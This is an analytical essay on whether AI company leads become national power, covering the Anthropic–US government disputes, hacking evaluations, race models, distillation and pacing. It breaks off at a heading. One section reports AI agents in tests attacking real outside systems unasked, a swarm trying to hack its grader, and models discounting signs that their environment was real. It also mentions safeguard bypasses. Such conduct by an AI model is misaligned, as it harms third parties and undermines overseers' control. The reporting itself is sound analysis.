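One theory, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in detail in *Superintelligence Strategy*, is that the country with the leading models will gain decisive power over the others. They expect AI agents to turn capital into labour, so that a country's economic power will depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. They also describe two military advantages. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its enemies without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example by destroying their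 infrastructure with a cyberweapon. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by finding every hidden submarine or shooting down every missile. They compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

Hendrycks and his co-authors note that powerful corporations are paying for today's projects to build superintelligence, yet they write as if states would hold the resulting power. Their nuclear analogy also gives reason for caution about how much power a lead would bring. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not have to turn a company's lead into state power because it had built the bombs itself. It still could not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe.

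*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state could not easily get a strategic monopoly, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. It also argues that successful adoption of AI will help determine national strength, which puts it closer to the theory that a state's power depends on how well it adopts AI than its discussion of superweapons suggests.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as machinery or computers, through their whole economies, which takes decades. In his view, this matters more than being the first to invent something or dominating a fashionable new industry.

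Ding's evidence comes from three industrial revolutions. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, he says that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands in the first because it gradually spread iron machinery throughout its economy, not because of cotton, the usual explanation. In the late nineteenth century the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its industries, although Germany led in chemicals. In the 1980s Japan led in chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* summarises Ding's explanation that Japan did not because America had more software engineers and computer scientists and so used computers in more places.

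Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because it has more people with the right skills across different sectors. This contradicts the common assumption that the United States is better at inventing technology and China is better at applying it. If Gul is right that Beijing now cares more about practical applications than about AGI, Chinese policy may be moving in the direction Ding recommends.

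Three cases are a small sample, and each has other possible explanations. Japan's banking crisis of the 1990s, for example, would have hurt its economy however well the country used computers. The theory also concerns productivity over decades, so it is little help in understanding a sudden military breakthrough.

The main disagreement is about labour. In Ding's cases, a technology spread only as fast as people learned to use it. If AI systems can do the work of the engineers who install them, a country with the best models and the most chips could avoid much of that delay. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect something like this. But however capable these systems were, the state would need their owner's permission to use them, generals would have to decide how far to trust them, and new weapons would need factories and tests.

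### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The American government can stop a company's product much faster than it can put it to use. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

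Amazon researchers prompted the order by finding a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, could find the same software flaws. If so, the order kept from foreigners a capability that a Chinese company already offered them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but its claim was specific enough for others to check.

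The order also affected American officials. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which had been trying since February to stop using Anthropic's products and whose leaders called the company a security risk. The NSA still relied on Anthropic until the order, which came from another department, interrupted its access.

On 26 June the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

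The episode gave the government better access to future models. Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to set aside staff and compute for government testing. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners first, after talking to officials. Early testing lets officials learn sooner what a model could do for them, though it does not license them to use the model in operations.

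*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the use of export controls against a released model as an escalation. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the risk of officials switching off Anthropic's models at any time also complicates the company's plan to list its shares. A government that frequently exercises this power could weaken the companies whose lead it wants to use.

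### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions on the military's use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

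The California court found that Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Pentagon already had the model, so the dispute was about whether a supplier may set any conditions on its use.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and keep it out of government work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to serve national defence, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. The threats contradict each other, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger and the other that it is indispensable. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology.

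Courts have since disagreed about the government's powers. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. According to the judge, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some security tasks, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, but this is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because nobody can rule out the same risk in any supplier's model.

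Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that sided with the executive.

Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. If their models are about as good, the Pentagon lost little by dropping Claude, and no single lab's lead is essential to American power. But Hegseth also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and his department kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the ban. A state can also find it hard to stop using a model it has built into its work. In late September, seven months after Trump's order, the department was still removing Claude from its systems.

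### Claude in the Maven targeting system

The war between the United States and Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. The Pentagon used Maven, a system from the American software company Palantir that helps officers find and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Claude was reportedly running inside Maven at the time.

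The use of Claude, a commercial model, by armed forces in a war looks like the best example of a company's lead becoming state power. But the number of strikes measures only speed, and Claude was one part of a system that the Pentagon had been developing since 2017. Nobody has published how many of the targets officers would have found without Claude.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, and by 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. If the press reports are right, the failures were in the data and staff training, and a better model would not necessarily have fixed them. A faster system can make such failures worse, because it gives officers less time to notice that the information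 about a building is old.

Anthropic built the leading model, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision. His answer fits the California court's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses its model.

### The British test of hacking ability

The strongest recent evidence for the decisive-lead theory comes from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with good security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168 and in a median time of 15.4 hours (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

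| Model | Result on Zero Energy | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 runs that finished | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | $168 |

OpenAI had released its GPT-5.6 models in July, so its models went from never succeeding to always succeeding within about five months. A lead of a few months can therefore mean that one state can break into such a network cheaply and another cannot.

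The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI also turned off the safeguards that ordinary customers face, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). A government with a suitable agreement could have them turned off too, so the version without safeguards is the relevant one for judging state power.

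The British government got this ability from an American company before the public release, although Britain has no company of its own that competes with OpenAI. A friendly state can therefore get some of the benefit of a foreign company's lead. It could also lose that benefit suddenly if the US government repeated its June order.

Rivals are also catching up. In April Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's earlier, easier test network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In July the open-weight Kimi K3 completed a similar attack once. AISI found that the hacking gap between open-weight and leading models had narrowed since 2025, when it was 6 to 10 months, but warned that open models might not repeat the most recent jumps.

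Defenders can use AI too. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. But states try to hide their spying, so the lack of a visible rise is only weak evidence that no government is using these models. Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

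### Where conversion is quick and where it is slow

The times in this table are rough estimates for a state that already has a contract with a leading lab.

| Use | What the state still has to do | Likely time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking and finding software flaws | Choose targets, authorise the operation, control the model | Days to months |
| Translating and sorting intelligence | Put the model on secret networks, check its work | Months |
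| Choosing military targets | Connect sensors and databases, keep them current, train officers | Years |
| Drones and other new weapons | Design, test and manufacture equipment | Years |
| Productivity across the economy | Reorganise firms and public services, train millions of workers | Years to decades |

A company's lead in hacking becomes state power quickly because the state can use the model's output directly and a small team can supervise it. The decisive-lead theory is most convincing here, although the advantage may last only until defenders fix the flaws being exploited. It could still matter a great deal if a state used it at the start of a war, when the other side had no time to fix them.

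Diffusion theory fits the uses at the bottom of the table better. Many firms in Europe or India can buy the same American models as firms in Ohio, so a lab's nationality matters less than how well each country's firms use the models. The leads of a few months that newspapers report after each release therefore hardly matter for long-run productivity.

### How firmly each state holds its companies

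Conversion also depends on how much power a government has over its companies. The Chinese state appears to have the stronger hold.

| Power | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop a model | Export controls, within hours in June 2026 | Security assessments before public release, and orders afterwards |
| Demand help | Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use | A 2017 law obliges organisations to support intelligence work |
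| Hold on to staff | Few powers over citizens who resign or move | Officials can bar founders from leaving, as with Manus |
| What a company can do about it | Sue, and sometimes win | Negotiate in private or move abroad early |

Chinese regulators can use a tiny shareholding to put a director on a company's board. A Chinese lab that refused the army's terms as publicly as Anthropic did would have little hope of winning in court. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. American officials have their own reasons to make this claim, but DeepSeek would find it hard to refuse if those services asked for help.

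China's firm control over its companies mostly solves the problem of access to their models. But it does not give the Chinese army more chips to run those models, and export controls make chips scarce. It also does not help officers learn when to distrust a model, which American forces have had more chance to learn in recent wars, through painful experience. Founders who fear the state may also build their companies elsewhere.

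The Chinese state can also use models from companies it has no authority over. In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Reuters could not confirm how capable the tool was. The researchers did not need a contract with Meta or an order from Beijing, because Meta had already published the weights.

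## Safety risks of each race, and how one race speeds the other

A government that wants to use its companies' AI models has a reason to hurry those companies, which are already racing one another. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how racing to build the first very powerful AI makes a disaster more likely. The competing teams in the model can be companies or states.

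### The race model

Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

In the model by Armstrong and his colleagues, a team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. They call *e* enmity, meaning how much a team minds a rival winning. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Another number, μ, sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Skill mostly decides the race when μ is large, so a team gains little by cutting corners, but when μ is small, a team can win by being slightly more reckless than the others.

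Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. If all *n* teams choose the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team then lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = μ/(*n* × *e*), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

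If μ = 1, a race among five companies with *e* = 0.4 is as dangerous as a race between two states with *e* = 1. In both races *n* × *e* is 2, so *s* is 0.5 and half of all such races end in disaster. Merging the five companies into three would raise *s* to 0.83. The United States and China cannot merge, but *s* would reach 1 if each minded the other's success half as much. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured *e* or μ for real companies or states.

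The two races are equally dangerous only if the teams know nothing about skill. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own skill or everyone's. With the same numbers, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Five companies, *e* = 0.4 | Two states, *e* = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 50% |
| Its own skill | 68% | 67% |
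| Everyone's skill | 60% | 67% |

When everyone's skill is public, the most skilled team always wins, but its safety is only Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team. If it were any safer, the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it, so a narrow lead is dangerous. The bottom row is closer to the AI industry of 2026 than the top one, because labs can test a rival's product the day it comes out, though not the models the rival keeps private.

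The model assumes one race, one winner and one moment when disaster can happen, whereas real labs release many models and can learn from small failures. It assumes every team minds losing to each rival equally, although the head of an American lab may mind losing to DeepSeek much more than losing to Google. It also assumes a disaster is equally bad for every team. But a company can lose no more than it owns, however much harm it does to everyone else, so the model may understate the danger from companies. Finally, it treats the teams as separate, although the two states write the rules for the five companies.

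*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) removes one of these limits by letting two companies choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. When the hazard is low, racing is a stable outcome, and companies that start out equal on safety cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown. When the hazard is intermediate, both racing and a joint slowdown are stable, so the result depends on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes slowing down more likely, but racing can remain stable even when safety research moves almost as fast as development.

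There is also some evidence from human players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 172 pairs played a race. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

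The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a 90% maximum chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were nearly twice as high when the opponent had just done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The players seem to have reacted more to their rival than to the danger. But they were risking only their own winnings, so the experiment shows little about how people behave when the harm falls on others.

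### What competition has done to company safety

Companies' own policies provide the clearest evidence that commercial competition weakens safety. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The revision lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must publicly acknowledge that it is relaxing the requirements.

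The reason for this clause is sensible, since OpenAI protects few people by withholding a dangerous ability that is already on sale elsewhere. But the clause also ties OpenAI's safeguards to those of its least careful competitor, much like the process that Armstrong and colleagues imagine, in which each team cuts its safety a little in response to the others. A clause in OpenAI's older Charter works in the opposite direction. It promises that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does (quoted in Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*).

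Anthropic also changed its policy in February 2026, withdrawing a promise not to train stronger models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors pressed ahead. Two leading labs have therefore cited competition as a reason for weakening their commitments, although weaker commitments do not always lead to less safe models.

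The evidence on testing is weaker. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to look for dangers in new models, when they used to have months. The people it spoke to blamed pressure to keep up with rivals. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both accounts could be true, but automated tests are least useful for finding dangers nobody has thought of yet.

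### The attacks on outside systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models under test attacked real systems without being asked to. The most serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets unrelated to its task, sacrificed individual members for the group, and tried to hack the system grading its work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

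His own company, Anthropic, had similar but less severe incidents. Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems.

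All of this happened during a commercial race, but nobody has shown that the race caused it. A lab with no competitors could also misconfigure a test or train a model that pursues a goal too single-mindedly. Competition may have contributed by hurrying staff into mistakes or by pushing labs to train models faster than they could study them. Amodei says only that commercial incentives can worsen such risks. He has a business interest in drawing attention to OpenAI's worst failure, though he includes Anthropic's incidents in the same argument.

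The resignations that autumn are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Coxon left before his shares had vested, so he will not profit if his warnings make Anthropic look more powerful and valuable. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

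These are good reasons to believe that some well-informed people think the labs are careless. But a lab can be careless because of competition, overconfident leaders, or poor staff management, and a resignation rarely shows which.

Competition can also improve safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies try to win customers by being safer. A business that hands its files to an AI agent has a strong reason to avoid one known for breaking into other people's systems. This pressure works best on faults that customers can see and that harm them. It gives a lab much less reason to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm people who aren't its customers.

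### What competition has done to safety between states

The evidence that competition between states makes AI less safe is thinner, partly because governments publish less about their mistakes. Military use is the obvious place to look for it. If press accounts of the Minab strike are right, American forces relied too much on a fast targeting system, but they were hurrying because of a war with Iran, not competition with China.

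If a military AI accident is kept secret, no one outside the armed forces can learn from it. Companies disclosed the hacking incidents of 2026 within months, so other labs could check their own tests for the same mistakes. The Pentagon had still not published its findings on Minab by late November. In the race model, teams are safer when they do not know their rivals' skill, but the model does not include learning from accidents.

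Neither the US nor China has agreed to slow down. When Trump and Xi met at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, China's official summary had a single line on AI safety. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). Distrust between the two countries is one reason neither has agreed to slow down. But American companies also lobby against limits at home, and both governments want the economic benefits of AI, so they might be reluctant to slow down even without a rival.

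### A simulation of both races at once

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI races that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its AI research effort between projects. All the teams act at the same time and may keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides the results, often with dice, and the game continues until one or more teams can deploy AI powerful enough to transform society.

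Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. At least 39 of the 43 included some people who worked on AI or were training to. The main findings bear on both races:

- **Companies.** When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They told governments that safety mattered and often neglected it themselves until the end. Players generally portrayed the companies as less careful than either government.
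- **States.** In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it deploying its AI. Players portrayed China as at least as careful about safety as the United States.
- **Both together.** In most games the governments raced through companies, by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. Teams usually split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.
- **Agreements.** Few games produced an agreement to slow down, and at least one party usually broke it. The good outcomes almost always involved coordination between rivals.

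No team delayed its final deployment over safety, even though many of the players cared about AI safety in real life and the facilitators explicitly offered a delay in almost every game. Waiting may have felt pointless because players lose nothing when a game ends in catastrophe and a session lasted less than five hours on average.

Other findings are partly built into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed it to make companies race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that governments fell behind. They also ran the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they had structured notes on only 17 of the 43 games. Most players came from Europe and North America, so their picture of a careful Chinese government is an educated guess. The study is more useful for suggesting how the two races could interact than for estimating how often they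 will.

### Foreign releases as a reason for speed at home

The two races speed each other up when a company cites a foreign rival's progress as a reason not to slow down. Thorbecke calls this America's favourite "but-China" argument. Amodei accepts part of the argument. He says that not building AI would hand it to authoritarian powers, and he wants a slowdown that preserves the American lead.

Labs may use a foreign release to justify speed that it did little to cause. A lab cannot build a frontier model in the few weeks after a rival's launch, but it can release a model earlier and test it less. A foreign release could therefore affect safety more than research.

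Thorbecke thinks the argument is getting weaker because Chinese companies have become more careful. She cites an analysis in which only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer. But since then, Tencent has published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including independent tests for extreme risks. DeepSeek paid outsiders to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages after security reviews. In September the Chinese government added loss of control to the risks in its AI safety framework.

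These steps are evidence against the claim that Chinese labs ignore safety. But they do not show that any of those labs would slow down if American labs did, since a company can test its models carefully and still build the next one as fast as it can.

### Government contracts as a commercial prize

States also speed up the commercial race by buying from the companies in it. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. When Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic in February 2026, OpenAI announced within hours that it would supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement kept limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons similar to those Anthropic had wanted. He later admitted OpenAI had rushed the announcement.

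This case is mild, because OpenAI at least claimed to have kept the limits, but it shows how a government can use one lab's eagerness to resist another's conditions. Money alone hardly explains the eagerness, since $200 million is about half a percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue in July 2026. Good relations with officials who control export licences and permits may be worth much more. In quite a few of the simulated games, American companies agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for resources or favourable policy.

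### Distillation

Distillation lets developers in one country benefit from the other's progress by training their own models on a stronger model's answers and, where possible, its reasoning. The technique is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

American officials accused Moonshot of distillation soon after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations. China's commerce ministry then said that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models" (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

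On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, published a much more detailed accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and that distillation was the core of their strategy. The companies allegedly hid their location behind resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and switched routes automatically when an American lab blocked one.

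Some of the details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied from a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, before most of the models on the list. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may mean later updates to DeepSeek's models.

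The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 was on sale for only about 18 days before K3's release, three in June and the rest in July. That was enough time to collect answers for the last stage of training, but not to build a model of K3's size from them.

The agencies accuse companies of the copying and say only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it, not that it ordered or paid for it. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, did not make this distinction when he said the same day that "the Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us".

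The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). She did not address the specific claims. Her reply is also hard to reconcile with the commerce ministry's complaint in July, which treated distillation as something companies in both countries do. Later that month China warned of "countermeasures" if Washington tried to constrain its models, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

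The best evidence that distillation is widespread comes from Chinese documents. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and finds increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

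Distillation can also pass an American company's work to the Chinese military. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), based on an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reports that military researchers trained Chinese systems on the output of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Papers and patents are evidence of research, but the systems they describe may never have entered service.

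Rivalry among the American labs makes the copying harder to stop, because a suspicious customer blocked by one lab can go to another. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) describes allegations that the two Chinese companies turned to OpenAI's newest model after Anthropic tightened its defences. The American agencies therefore want the labs to share information about suspicious accounts and to give suspected copiers subtly altered answers.

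In the race model, the leader's safety is Δ/*e*, so a rival that halves the lead by distilling the leader's model also halves the leader's safety. An American lab that expects a Chinese rival to catch up within months has less time for testing.

But distillation also weakens the case for racing. If it is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, as the American agencies say, then an American slowdown would leave those companies with less to copy, and they would slow down too. American officials can consistently claim both that China depends on copying American models and that it would race ahead without them only if Chinese labs could quickly switch to their own research. Their progress since the American labs tightened their defences will be the best evidence of whether they can.

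## Ways to slow the companies without losing national position

If Chinese labs get much of their progress by copying American models, American labs could slow down and keep most of their lead. This matters for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models become more capable without stopping development. Amodei published a plan for pacing on 12 September 2026. More than 1,300 employees of American frontier labs signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, according to Fist and Khan, two analysts at the think tank IFP. In a September 2026 poll, 55% of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

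Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps. First, each lab would let outside evaluators work inside the company. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei also wants to keep export controls on chips.

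| Whom it binds | Measure | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company | Resident outside evaluators, voluntary delays | Its competitors carry on |
| Every lab in one country | Mandatory tests, licences, waiting periods, agreed limits | Foreign labs catch up, or officials measure the wrong thing |
| Foreign labs | Export controls on chips | Buyers evade them, and the leading labs do not slow down |
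| Labs in both countries | An agreement with inspections | One side cheats, or neither signs |

### How long a lead lasts if the leader slows down

Suppose American labs are *L* months ahead of Chinese labs and both are moving at the same pace. The American labs then slow to a fraction *r* of that pace. If Chinese progress did not depend on American progress, the lead would shrink by 1 − *r* months every month.

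But suppose a share *k* of Chinese progress depends on American progress, through distillation, published methods or products that engineers can study. That share slows too, so the Chinese pace falls to (1 − *k*) + *kr*. The American pace is *r*, so the gap closes by (1 − *k*)(1 − *r*) each month and the lead lasts *L*/((1 − *k*)(1 − *r*)) months.

If American labs have an eight-month lead and slow to three-quarters of their old pace, the lead lasts 32 months when *k* is 0 and 64 months when *k* is 0.5.

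Slowing down is meant to give more time before models reach a dangerous level. In 32 months at three-quarters pace, the American labs make 24 months' worth of progress, so they gain eight months. In 64 months they make 48 months' worth and gain 16. The time gained is always *L*/(1 − *k*), whatever *r* is, so slowing more sharply uses up the lead sooner without gaining more time.

| Estimate of the American lead | Months | Lasts if *k* = 0 | Lasts if *k* = 0.5 | Time gained if *k* = 0.5 |
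| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release, October 2026 | 1.7 | 7 | 14 | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI's 2026 average for open-weight models | 4 | 16 | 32 | 8 |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 16 |
| Anthropic's target, low end | 12 | 48 | 96 | 24 |
| Anthropic's target, high end | 24 | 96 | 192 | 48 |

The table assumes three-quarters pace throughout. If *k* is 0, the time gained equals the lead itself.

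An eight-month lead would give Amodei his extra year only if at least a third of Chinese progress depended on American labs. Two years would require at least two-thirds. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months is a target, not a measured lead.

Stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead, but it would also make Chinese labs depend less on American ones. If a crackdown raised the lead, *L*, from 8 months to 12 and cut the dependence, *k*, from 0.5 to 0.2, the time gained would fall from 16 months to 15. A policy that helps American companies race may therefore do little to help them slow down.

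The formula also assumes that the two countries' labs start at the same pace. Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, disputes this in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Parrack estimates that the US has about 9 times as much compute as China, and that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Doubling the number of experiments does not double the speed of research, so the lab's advantage may make it only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could therefore slow to just over half its pace without losing ground. By the same relationship, slowing research to three-quarters pace would require cutting research compute by a little over 40%. The lab could use the freed chips to serve customers or study safety.

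However, if American labs were moving at nearly twice the Chinese pace, their lead should be growing fast. Epoch AI's estimate of the lead has risen only from three months to four, and copying may explain why it hasn't grown more. Parrack accepts that the lead is "functionally illusory" if rivals can steal model weights or methods overnight, and wants labs to use the slower period to improve their security.

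Parrack adds that pacing may not slow companies much, because hurrying causes setbacks. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and notified more than 100 organisations that its agents had misbehaved. These failures support pacing only if slower work would have prevented them, which is plausible for the misconfigured tests but harder to know for the models' behaviour.

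### Evaluators inside one company

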